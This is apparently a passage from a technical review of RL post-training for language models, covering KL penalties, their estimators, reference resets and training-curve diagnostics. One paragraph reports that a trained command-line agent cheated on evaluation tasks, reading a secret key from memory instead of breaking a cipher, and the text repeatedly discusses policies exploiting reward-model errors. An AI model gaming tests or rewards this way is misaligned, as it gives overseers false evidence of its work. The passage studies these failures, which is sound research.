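Suppose one correct form of answer makes up 60% of responses, another correct form makes up 20%, and the other 20% are wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so both correct forms have a normalized advantage of 0.5. If each form has its own weight, each batch raises the common form's log-weight three times as much as the rare form's, because the common form appears three times as often. The common form therefore becomes even more common relative to the rare one, although both earn the same reward. In a real network the forms share weights, so the effect could be weaker or stronger.

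*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies the collapse of strategies in RL with checkable rewards, derives a related equation for competition between responses that use the same strategy. The equation follows replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which types with an above-average advantage spread at the expense of the rest. It also includes random fluctuations, which matter because a response that becomes rare may not be sampled for many batches, and training cannot reinforce it during that time.

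A policy can lose variety on each prompt and still use different approaches across prompts. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can match different problems to different strategies that the model saw in pretraining. A test of variety should therefore compare both repeated responses to one prompt and responses to different prompts. The policy that repeated one string for every story opening would fail both comparisons, while a policy that chose the best strategy for each problem would fail only the first.

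### Tracing which habits training selects

The same population view could help predict side effects before a run starts. A behavior becomes more common if responses that contain it earn more reward than responses that do not. If the gap is g standard deviations and a fraction f of responses contain the behavior, those responses have a mean advantage of (1 − f)g, and the behavior's log-weight grows by kf(1 − f)g per batch. At the same gap, the log-weight of a behavior found in 1% of responses grows about 25 times more slowly than that of one found in 50%, so a behavior can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

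*Beam Model Technical Report* compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs. It found that a behavior's frequency after supervised fine-tuning helps predict its frequency after RL, but that RL can change this frequency dramatically. Including the behavior's reward advantage improved the predictions.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The paper checks the method on several RL pipelines. The main aim is to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

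This kind of method suits side effects that are visible in the sampled responses, such as language mixing. A developer could count how often mixing occurs, compare the rewards of responses with and without it, and see whether training favors mixing itself or something that tends to accompany it. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward works by making responses that mix languages score lower than those that don't.

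Selection explains the alignment tax less well. If no training prompt asks for a translation, no sampled response contains one, so there is no difference in reward between good and bad translations to measure. Translation gets worse because it shares weights with the behaviors that training does select. Apollo Research's method may help explain why a policy picks up a habit, but finding lost knowledge requires testing for it directly.

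## The KL penalty and other ways to hold the policy near a reference

Early RLHF recipes included a KL penalty as standard to keep the policy near the reference model. Many recipes from 2025 and 2026 set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero and control only the policy's distance from the sampler. Whether that is safe depends on what the penalty was doing, which differs for each of the three risks: shifting training data, reward-model exploitation and drift from the reference model.

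### What the penalty does for each risk

The KL penalty reduces exploitation by limiting how far a high score can raise a response's probability. In the three-response example, the exploit scores 6 higher than the good response, but the reference model produces it only 1/399 as often. Under the best policy, the exploit becomes more common than the good response once e^(6/β) exceeds 399, which happens when β falls below about 1.0. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, β would have to fall below about 0.47. Rarity under the reference model therefore gives only weak protection, because the β threshold depends on the logarithm of that rarity.

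The KL penalty directly counters drift from the reference model, but only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, which is why it could not restore InstructGPT's reading comprehension.

The KL penalty also affects how long the training data keep shifting. With a fixed reference model and a fixed β, the penalized objective has one best policy, and the data stop changing once training reaches it. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so the data can keep shifting as long as some change in wording raises the score.

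### Estimating the divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence would mean summing over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the policy sampled. For a sampled token, let u be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. John Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) describes the two estimators in common use:

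k1 = −log u

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The k1 estimator is the log-ratio from the original penalized reward. The k3 estimator adds u − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so both have the same average. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative.

k3 is far less noisy than k1 when the policy is close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each of two words a probability of 50%, and the policy gives them 55% and 45%. The true divergence is 0.005 nats. A single sample of k1 is either 0.095 or −0.105, while a single sample of k3 is either 0.004 or 0.006.

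The advantage disappears as the policy moves away. At 90% for word A and 10% for word B, the divergence is 0.368 nats, and the estimators give these values:

| Sampled word | Reference | Policy | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 0.588 | 0.143 |
| B | 50% | 10% | −1.609 | 2.391 |

Both columns still average 0.368 under the policy. But the policy now uses word B less than the reference model does, so subtracting k1 from the reward gives B a bonus, while subtracting k3 gives it a large penalty.

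### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT and other classic PPO recipes subtract each sampled token's KL estimate from the reward and treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. GRPO made it common to add the estimate to the loss instead and differentiate it. The two placements give different gradients, even with the same estimator.

The policy affects the average of an estimator k in two ways: it changes the value of k for each sample, and it changes which samples appear. The gradient therefore has two parts:

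∇ average(k) = average(∇k) + average(k ∇log π).

The gradient of the expected KL estimate k has two parts, one from differentiating k itself and one from the policy's effect on which samples are drawn. Putting k in the loss supplies only the first part, and putting it in the reward supplies only the second. For k1, the first part averages to zero, so k1 gives the correct gradient in the reward but only adds noise in the loss.

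For the two-word example, the table shows the average derivative of the penalty with respect to the logit of word A (its score before conversion to a probability). Training lowers the penalty, so a positive number means that A's probability is pushed down, back toward the reference model. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with all four combinations.

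| Estimator and placement | Push toward the reference | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.198 | |
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable, best scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable, lower scores |

With k3 in the reward, the gradient is about the right size but points in the wrong direction. Word B is already too rare, and the large penalty makes it rarer. With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), computed at each token. This differs from the gradient of the stated objective but still pulls the policy toward the reference model, which may be why GRPO works reasonably well with it.

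Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, at values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, every value led to some form of collapse. With k1 in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at three of the four values. The other two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward was more accurate than k3 in the loss, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Both stable combinations gave better results with a smaller β.

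These calculations assume fresh samples. When the sampler lags behind the policy, none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient for the whole response, but the penalty can still help. In asynchronous runs on an arithmetic game, with samples up to 20 updates old and β at only 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. The penalty was compensating for stale data, even though it measures distance from the reference model rather than from the older policy that generated the samples.

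In its report on V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek uses a simple fix for k3, multiplying it by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one before differentiating. The ratio equals 1 on a fresh sample, but its gradient is not zero and supplies the part of the KL gradient that k3 alone misses. DeepSeek also found that mathematics training sometimes went better with a weak KL penalty or none.

Some programs also clip each response's log-ratio to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme samples don't dominate. In their bound on RLHF's error, Tang and colleagues find that the sampling part is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, so a lower τ reduces noise. But clipping also changes the objective, and more samples can't undo that change. At β = 0.05 and τ = 10, a response with a log-ratio of 30 nats receives a penalty of 0.5, the same as one at 10 nats. The penalty therefore stops increasing when drift is large,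 which is when it matters most.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The right β depends on the scale of the rewards, which developers rarely know in advance. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence instead and let a controller find the β that produced it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, gives the rule:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

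Suppose the target KL divergence is 6 nats and the measured value is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The new β is 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02 times the old one. If the divergence stays at that level, β doubles in about 35 steps, because 1.02^35 is about 2.

Any divergence above 7.2 nats raises β by the same 2%, so β rises no faster when the divergence is far above the target than when it is modestly above it. This limit also keeps a noisy measurement from changing β much.

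A fixed target makes runs easier to compare, since different random seeds end up at about the same divergence. It also corrects for changes in reward scale. If retraining doubles a reward model's scores, the penalty's relative strength halves. The controller will restore it, but this takes at least 35 steps. The drawback is that each change in β alters the objective and the rewards that the critic has to predict.

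The controller also doesn't measure quality. It allows the policy 6 nats of KL whether it is improving or exploiting the reward model. If the policy needs 12 nats to learn a task, the controller will keep raising β, which prevents the policy from moving that far. According to Lambert, practitioners have now gone back to a small fixed β or no KL penalty.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Three studies seem to disagree about whether the penalty matters. Gao and colleagues found that it did not improve the gold score at a given KL and affected it much as early stopping would. Bai and colleagues used β = 0.001 and suspected that even this small penalty was unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues found a penalty with β = 0.05 critical for long, stable runs.

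The one benefit Gao and colleagues found was that runs with a penalty reached a higher *proxy* score at a given divergence. Theory predicts this, because the best policy under a penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. A policy that did better would also have a higher penalized reward. The penalty discourages changes that don't raise the proxy score, such as swapping one neutral wording for another, so more of the divergence comes from changes that do. Since the gold score did not rise as well, the extra proxy reward must have come from errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to their settings.

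Bai and colleagues never tested the penalty on its own, and their argument rests on a calculation. Their policies usually stayed within 100 nats of the initial model, and at β = 0.001 a divergence of 100 nats reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher wins 52.5% of comparisons, so the penalty could hardly influence training. Something else, most likely the length of the runs, must have kept the policies from diverging much further.

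At β = 0.05, the same 100 nats would cost 5 reward. But Zheng and colleagues also normalized and clipped their rewards, so their 0.05 and Bai and colleagues' 0.001 are not on the same scale. The studies also asked different questions:

| Study | What it measured or argued | When training ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward at each level of KL | Well past the peak |
| Bai and colleagues | Size of the penalty relative to the reward | Before the penalty became large |
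| Zheng and colleagues | Whether long runs stayed stable | After many more steps |

Most of the conflict disappears once we account for when training stops. A run without a penalty can pass through a good policy on its way to a bad one, so a developer who saves checkpoints and can recognize the best one loses little by omitting the penalty. Adding the penalty slows the run as it approaches its best policy, which makes the choice of checkpoint matter less. The penalty is therefore an imperfect substitute for knowing when to stop, because choosing β well takes the same knowledge of the true reward as choosing a checkpoint.

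Gao and colleagues measured a single gold score, which may not reflect damage to fluency or to skills that the prompts never test. Two policies with equal gold scores at equal KL could still differ in these respects, so the experiments tested whether the penalty is equivalent to early stopping only for the gold score, where they found that it was, and not for other qualities the penalty might protect.

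### When a limit on KL is not enough

Keeping the policy close to the reference does not always limit reward-model exploitation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no gain in true reward.

A distribution has a heavy upper tail in this sense if the average of e^(tX) is infinite for every positive t. Extreme values are then much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds x is 1/x². An error above one million has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model. Now consider a policy that gives such responses a total probability of 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its divergence is about

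0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) − 0.001 = 0.02 nats,

yet the average proxy reward has risen by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. If the errors were normally distributed, a budget of 0.02 nats would allow a gain of at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 standard deviations.

The KL penalty for making a rare response common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the reward model's error has a heavy tail, it grows faster than that logarithm, so the policy can always gain more reward, net of the penalty, by favoring even rarer responses. The true reward barely changes, provided it isn't heavy-tailed too, because 99.9% of responses are the same as before.

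When the reward r has a heavy tail under the reference model, the penalized objective has no best policy, and raising β does not change that. The upper limit on the penalized reward is β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, and a heavy tail makes Z infinite at every β.

The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that PPO will find them. A response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear in a training batch. Real reward models also have bounded scores on responses of limited length. In practice, the risk depends on whether errors grow quickly over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with extreme scores under open reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails.

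They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Overoptimization can still occur with light tails when the error is not independent, as in the three-response example, where the largest error is only 13. In practice, independence is the more doubtful of the two conditions.

### Charging more for rare responses

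Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), propose replacing KL with the χ² divergence, which for a single prompt is

χ² = average over π of (π/π_ref) − 1.

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio, while KL averages its logarithm, so the χ² divergence increases far more when the policy makes a rare response common. In the heavy-tail example, the χ² divergence is about one million, compared with a KL of 0.02.

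Their argument starts from the correlation κ between the proxy and true rewards under the reference model. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy then equals κ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − κ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √(1 − κ²) × √χ². Rearranging gives a guarantee:

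true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − κ²)χ²) ) / κ.

In the three-response example, κ is 0.70. Converting the results back to the original reward units gives:

| Policy | KL | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy at β = 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Best policy at β = 2 | 0.09 | 0.67 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 2.13 | 155 | −2.82 | −2.37 |

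As β falls from 2 to 1, KL grows 24-fold and χ² about 230-fold. The guarantee turns negative at β = 2, where the true reward has also fallen below its starting point. A developer who knew κ would have had a warning at a KL of only 0.09 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues regularize the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, instead of regularizing its choices in each situation separately. This matters in long tasks, where a small change in early choices can lead to entirely new situations. They report less reward hacking than with a KL penalty in four settings, including RLHF.

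The χ² divergence is hard to estimate. It equals C² − 1, where C is the coefficient in the bound by Tang and colleagues. When the KL divergence is 10 nats, the χ² divergence exceeds 22,000, and a few sampled responses can determine the whole estimate. The guarantee also requires a value for κ, which depends on the true reward, though a small set of careful human ratings could give a rough one.

### References that move

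A fixed reference model increasingly restricts the policy over a long run, because the KL penalty grows as the policy improves and moves further from the reference. Several methods therefore update the reference model during training.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) used a running average of the policy's weights as the reference, and lists this among the three changes that most improved its PPO runs, along with advantage normalization and large batches. If each step keeps 99% of the old average and adds 1% of the current policy, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 steps. After 1,000 steps in one direction, the penalty therefore reflects only the last tenth of the distance the policy has moved. It still discourages sudden changes, but the policy can keep drifting slowly indefinitely.

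DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with the KL coefficient β at 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the KL penalty came to dominate the loss and progress stalled, so it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy, at irregular intervals over more than 2,000 steps of training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. It did this when validation scores stopped improving or got worse, and reset the optimizer's accumulated averages at the same time.

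Repeated resets of this kind weaken the KL penalty. Training to the optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β). If the resulting policy becomes the new reference, training to the optimum again brings the total factor to exp(2r/β). After m rounds, the policy is the same as the one a single run would reach with a coefficient of β/m. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 4 lead to the best policy for β = 1. The true reward rises in the first round but ends at −0.98, even though β = 4 is safe for a single round.

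*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) introduces a method that moves the policy instead. Elastic Reset keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At intervals, it resets the policy to that average, then resets the average to the initial model. Each reset undoes part of the recent drift, and restarting the average from the initial model keeps pulling later resets toward that model. The policy quickly recovers its reward after each reset. On a French–English–German translation task used in earlier studies of language drift, and on two other tasks, Elastic Reset reached a higher reward with less drift than the other methods tested.

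| Method | What it still limits | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Running-average reference | Speed of movement over recent steps | Any limit on total drift |
| Periodic reference resets | Movement since the last reset | Any limit on total drift; errors become part of the new reference |
| Elastic Reset | Accumulated drift, at each reset | Control between resets, and some recent progress |

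Resetting the reference model suits rewards that a program can check, because there is less reason to pull the policy back toward the initial model if it now solves more problems. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty. With a learned reward model, a reset builds any exploitation that has already taken place into the new reference. In Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds, restarting from the supervised model worked best, which is consistent with this.

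### Why recent recipes dropped the penalty

*GLM-5* removes the KL penalty from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement", but reports no comparison of training with and without the penalty. The rewards at that stage were binary judgments on mathematics, science, code and tool use. IcePop and clipping controlled the policy's distance from the sampler.

GLM-5's developers let the policy drift while it was learning, and it gradually lost earlier skills as it was optimized for one goal after another. To recover them, a final stage used checkpoints from previous stages as teachers. Each token's advantage was the log of the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the policy. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this equals the negative of the KL divergence of the policy from the teacher. The stage therefore minimizes the same kind of divergence as a KL penalty,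 but it uses several reference models, each for its own type of prompt, and has no competing reward.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and trained with RL on general, coding and agent tasks. According to Lambert, the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. They block gradients from tokens whose log-ratio to the sampler falls outside a set interval.

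Lambert attributes the trend to a change in which failure is most urgent. When an agent takes more than 20 turns to finish a task, stale samples and software mismatch break a run long before distance from the initial model becomes a problem. Dropping the reference model also saves memory and computation.

### A small penalty in TMax

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on this choice in *TMAX*, a recipe for training command-line agents. They generated 14,600 tasks, each with its own software environment and automatic tests, and trained Qwen models on them with RL alone. The main model had 9 billion parameters. Each training step used 8 tasks with 32 attempts at each, and an attempt could run to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls. Generation and training ran asynchronously, and DPPO controlled the policy's distance from the sampler.

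Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, which Ivison and colleagues trace to several causes. Qwen 3.5 combines different kinds of layers, which makes numerical disagreement between the two programs more common. Long interactions also made training less stable. In pilot experiments, instability grew after 10 turns and did not appear below 5. Overloaded machines also slowed commands during training in ways that did not occur in evaluation.

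Several changes made training more stable:

- Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision greatly reduced the largest disagreements between the two programs.
- DPPO limited the collapse that occurred with GRPO.
- Groups of 32 attempts were more stable than groups of 8.
- A small KL penalty made collapses less severe, but the reward was lower overall than in runs without one.

The final recipe leaves the penalty out, and the released model's card, Ai2's *tmax 9b* (2026), lists a KL coefficient of 0.0. The 9-billion-parameter model improved well beyond its training tasks:

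| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Lite (command-line tasks) | 41.9% | 57.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder command-line tasks) | 16.1% | 28.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| AIME (competition mathematics, with tools) | 73.3% | 91.1% |

The gains in bug fixing and mathematics are evidence that training did not broadly damage related skills. They do not show how it affected abilities further from the training tasks, such as conversation or translation.

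Ivison and colleagues report the finding about the penalty in a single remark, without the value of β or a curve, so it is unclear how much reward was lost or whether a smaller β would have avoided the loss. The way they chose their final model also favored leaving the penalty out. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on Terminal-Bench Lite and kept the best one, so a collapse at step 400 loses only the progress that later steps might have made. This is early stopping with a benchmark in place of Gao and colleagues' gold reward model, and a developer who can stop at the right time has less need for a penalty. But Ivison and colleagues expect that longer stable runs would improve the results.

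### From checkable rewards to learned ones

Part of the TMax result should carry over to RLHF. Rounding differences and stale samples occur whatever the source of the reward, so a run with a learned reward model has just as much need to control the policy's distance from the sampler. If the KL penalty in an RLHF run is mainly compensating for those problems, a more direct control such as DPPO can probably replace it while reducing reward less.

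The case for removing the penalty altogether is weaker, because a learned reward rarely scores two responses equally, so training on it tends to keep moving the policy away from the reference. Without a KL penalty, the policies trained by Ziegler and colleagues and by Çağatan and Akgün went wrong even though they were trained on fresh samples.

Choosing when to stop training is also harder when the goal is conversation quality. Ivison and colleagues used Terminal-Bench Lite as an inexpensive, independent measure of success every 100 steps. The nearest equivalent for conversation is a new round of human comparisons.

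Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimization, but a policy can still exploit them when the checks are weak. In a later revision of their paper, Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit the original TMax tasks. The audit flagged 76% as having tests too weak to confirm that the task was complete, and another 11% as exposing the answer or the tests. They also found two clear cases where the trained model cheated on evaluation tasks. In one, it read a secret key from memory instead of breaking a cipher. Both attempts scored zero because those tests were sound, but weaker tests in training could have rewarded the same behavior.

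GLM-5 also has a stage with learned rewards, for general conversation. Its developers combine fixed rules, reward models that output a score and language models that write out their judgments, because the scoring models are easier to exploit and the written judgments are noisier. They also add responses by human experts as examples of style, since training only on the model's own output tended to make its writing verbose and formulaic. These measures address the same weaknesses as a KL penalty, but the developers used them all together, so the results do not show how well any of them would work alone.

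A direct test would be to train two policies with DPPO against the same learned reward model, adding a KL penalty to only one, and have people compare their outputs at several points in training. If the policy without the penalty did as well at its best checkpoint but worse later, early stopping would explain the difference. If it did worse throughout, the penalty would be providing some protection that control over the sampler does not.

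## How the three risks show up in training curves

People can judge a policy's responses at only a few points in a run. Between those points, developers rely on training curves, which plot numbers the program records at every step, such as average reward, response length and KL divergence from the reference model. Almost all of these numbers can change for harmless reasons as well as harmful ones.

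### A rising reward without better answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that reward and training-loss curves can be misleading. They used standard PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model on Chinese prompts, some testing helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward rose and the loss converged without a matching gain in human or GPT-4 evaluations.

The reward model's worst mistakes on its test data may explain this. In Chinese, it favored long answers that invented facts over shorter correct ones. In English, it gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. Its accuracy was also a poor guide to how well it would work in PPO. Accuracy improved little after the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version.

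Zheng and colleagues then compared good and bad policies to find more informative measurements. KL from the reference model, response length and perplexity all changed markedly when the reward and human judgment diverged. The policy had undergone pattern collapse, producing uniformly longer responses with lower perplexity.

### Why perplexity fell

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Perplexity usually measures how well a model predicts human text, so lower is better, but here it measures how well the policy predicts its own responses. A policy that always writes the same phrases predicts them almost perfectly, so its perplexity falls toward 1 as its responses lose variety.

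Perplexity is also directly related to the KL divergence. If both models score the same sampled tokens,

KL per token = log(perplexity under the reference model) − log(perplexity under the policy).

Suppose the policy's perplexity falls from 3 to 1.5 while the reference model's perplexity on the same responses stays at 3. The divergence is then log 2, or 0.69 nats per token, which adds up to about 139 nats over 200 tokens. All of this divergence comes from lost variety, because the text is as likely under the reference model as before. If the reference model's perplexity rises instead, the text has become unusual, as in the gibberish that PPO produced without a KL penalty. Recording both perplexities distinguishes these two kinds of drift and adds almost no computation, because the program already computes both sets of probabilities.

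### A long tail of high scores

Zheng and colleagues also plotted the distribution of reward scores on held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The distribution kept its shape while training was stable but developed a long tail of very high scores after the collapse.

The average reward doesn't show whether a gain comes from a few high-scoring responses. If 95% of responses still score 0 and 5% score 10, the average is 0.5, the same as if every response had improved by 0.5, but the median is still 0. Plotting the median and the 99th percentile next to the average shows the difference, and the highest-scoring responses are the ones to read first.

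Zheng and colleagues argue that each prompt has its own upper limit on reward, so the best policy should appear before the collapse. Once a policy reaches the limit on easy prompts, it can raise its average reward only by improving on the other prompts or by exploiting errors in the reward model.

### What stabilized the runs

Zheng and colleagues tested the common modifications to PPO and judged them mainly by the same curves.

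| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Same pattern as standard PPO |
| Normalizing and clipping rewards | More stable, but some settings still drifted toward collapse |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty with β = 0.05 | Stable for longer, with KL close to zero |
| Entropy bonus | Worked only with careful tuning; a 10% change in its clipping threshold caused failure |
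| Different ranges for PPO's ratio clip | Little effect, and less stable than with a KL penalty |
| Limiting the size of the gradient | No clear difference |
| Training the critic before PPO | More stable |
| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

A short test may miss instability. A run that clipped normalized rewards at 0.3 looked stable for a while, but its metrics kept rising, so Zheng and colleagues expected it to collapse if training continued. Looser clipping led to higher rewards late in training, but the responses were not necessarily better.

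PPO-max, the recipe from Zheng and colleagues, normalizes and clips rewards using a running mean and variance, then adds the KL penalty. It initializes the critic from the reward model and trains the critic before PPO begins. It also limits the size of the gradient, clips the critic's loss, keeps only a small buffer of past responses and adds a loss on pretraining text. A 10,000-step run with this recipe remained stable. Zheng and colleagues did not remove the parts one at a time from the full recipe, so it is unclear which were necessary.

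Human evaluators preferred the English PPO-max model to the supervised model by 62% to 5% on harmlessness and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness. The rest were ties. When GPT-4 judged the models against ChatGPT on harmlessness, the English model's share of losses fell from 45% to 24%, and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%.

Scores still fell on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Training on pretraining text as well made the decline smaller. A run can therefore be stable and produce better responses while the policy loses knowledge that none of the usual curves measure. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than final quality, and that the field still needs a better indicator of quality during training.

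### Ten signals and their innocent explanations

The table combines these findings with the mechanisms described earlier and the monitoring advice in *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide.

| Signal | Healthy shape | Warning shape | Possible risk | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Rises, then levels off | Keeps climbing, or grows a long tail | Exploitation | Real improvement |
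| Held-out judgment | Rises with the reward | Flat or falling while the reward rises | Exploitation or reference drift | Too few comparisons, or a biased judge |
| KL to the reference | Rises, then slows or wanders | Accelerates or jumps | Reference drift or exploitation | Longer responses, or a useful new format |
| KL to the sampler | Small and steady | Grows or spikes | Non-stationarity: stale samples or software mismatch | One unusual batch |
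| Entropy | Falls slowly | Drops toward zero, or shoots up | Pattern collapse, or incoherent text | Prompts with only one good answer |
| Response length | Settles near a new level | Climbs steadily, or becomes uniform | Exploitation or pattern collapse | Tasks that need longer answers |
| Perplexity of the policy's own responses | Falls slowly | Approaches 1 | Pattern collapse | More quotation or fixed formatting |
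| Clipped fraction | Low and steady | Climbs | Non-stationarity: updates too large | More passes over each batch |
| Critic error | Falls, then stays low | Rises again | Non-stationarity: critic lag | Larger reward scale |
| Gradient norm | Steady, with isolated spikes | Spikes become larger or more frequent | Non-stationarity or numerical failure | A batch with unusually long responses |

The average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens estimates the policy's entropy per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. The entropy and perplexity curves therefore do not provide independent evidence.

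Von Csefalvay gives rules of thumb from practice for some of these signals. Warning signs include a clipped fraction above 30%, an average response length more than 30% away from the supervised model's, and more than 20% of responses reaching the length limit. These fixed thresholds aren't adjusted for the settings of a run. For example, the clipped fraction is always zero when there is only one gradient step per batch and the sampling and training software match.

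Two of the signals are easier to interpret after a simple correction. The KL divergence of a whole response grows with its length, so dividing by the number of tokens shows whether the policy's choices have changed or its answers have merely become longer. For the critic, the useful measure is the share of the variation in returns that its predictions explain:

1 − (variance of prediction errors) / (variance of returns).

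If the critic's errors have a variance of 0.04 and the returns a variance of 0.4, the critic explains 90% of the variation in returns. If the responses later become so similar that the variance of returns falls to 0.05, a critic with the same error variance explains only 20%. The raw error curve stays flat, although the critic has become much less useful.

Held-out judgment is the only signal in the table that measures quality directly. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the reward and KL curves together cannot reveal overoptimization, because the reward still rises and the KL stays within its limit, as the objective specifies. The curves are especially uninformative if a controller adjusts β to hold the KL at a target, because the KL curve then stays flat. The paper also notes that developers often omit an independent evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

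### Negative KL estimates

A KL divergence is never negative, but a training program's estimate of it can be, sometimes only because of noise. In the earlier two-word example, where the policy gives the words probabilities of 55% and 45% and the reference model gives each 50%, the true divergence is 0.005 nats. The average of the k1 estimator is negative about 31% of the time with 100 samples, but almost never with 10,000.

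A large or persistent negative value usually means that the samples did not come from the policy whose probabilities the program is using. If q is the distribution that actually produced the samples, the k1 estimate averages to

KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π).

The second term is zero when q is the policy. Otherwise, the estimate is negative whenever the samples fit the reference model better than they fit the policy.

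A minimum response length can make the KL estimate negative. Suppose that at some point the policy would end its answer with a probability of 99.9%, and the reference model with a probability of 50%. The minimum length blocks the end marker and forces another token. If both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions, the policy gives each of them 1/500 of the probability that the reference model does, so k1 is −log 500, or about −6.2 nats. Twenty such tokens add up to −124 nats. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty then adds 6.2 to the reward, which can easily outweigh the reward model's score. Switching to the k3 estimator would make the estimate positive but wouldn't correct the error, since k3 would give about +493 nats for each forced token.

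Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem when they needed continuations that ended a sentence at about the right place. During PPO they sampled from the policy as usual and gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a period in the required range, so the policy learned the format through its reward.

*Unstable PPO training*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, describes a more extreme failure. A user was training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a classifier as the reward model. The run logged a KL of −5,529.82 and an average probability ratio of about 2.4 quadrillion, and soon failed with invalid numbers. The warning message suggested checking the generation settings. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure, and setting a minimum length, which can itself produce negative KL estimates, did not help. The user did not find the cause.

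When samples come from the old policy, the ratio of new to old token probabilities has an expected value of exactly 1, because the new probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1. If the average ratio is far from 1, either a few tokens dominate the average or the recorded probabilities do not match the samples.

Checking the log-ratios before the first update can reveal some of these errors. The policy and the reference model are identical then, so every token's log-ratio should be zero, apart from rounding. Any other value suggests the wrong reference checkpoint, misaligned tokens or dropout left on during scoring. Errors in the generation settings appear only after the policy has changed, so the next check is to remove every restriction on sampling and see whether the negative values disappear.

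### A healthy run without a penalty

KL from the reference model can rise during a healthy run. Lambert shows curves from a run that trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning and with β = 0. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert calls a healthy shape. But a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

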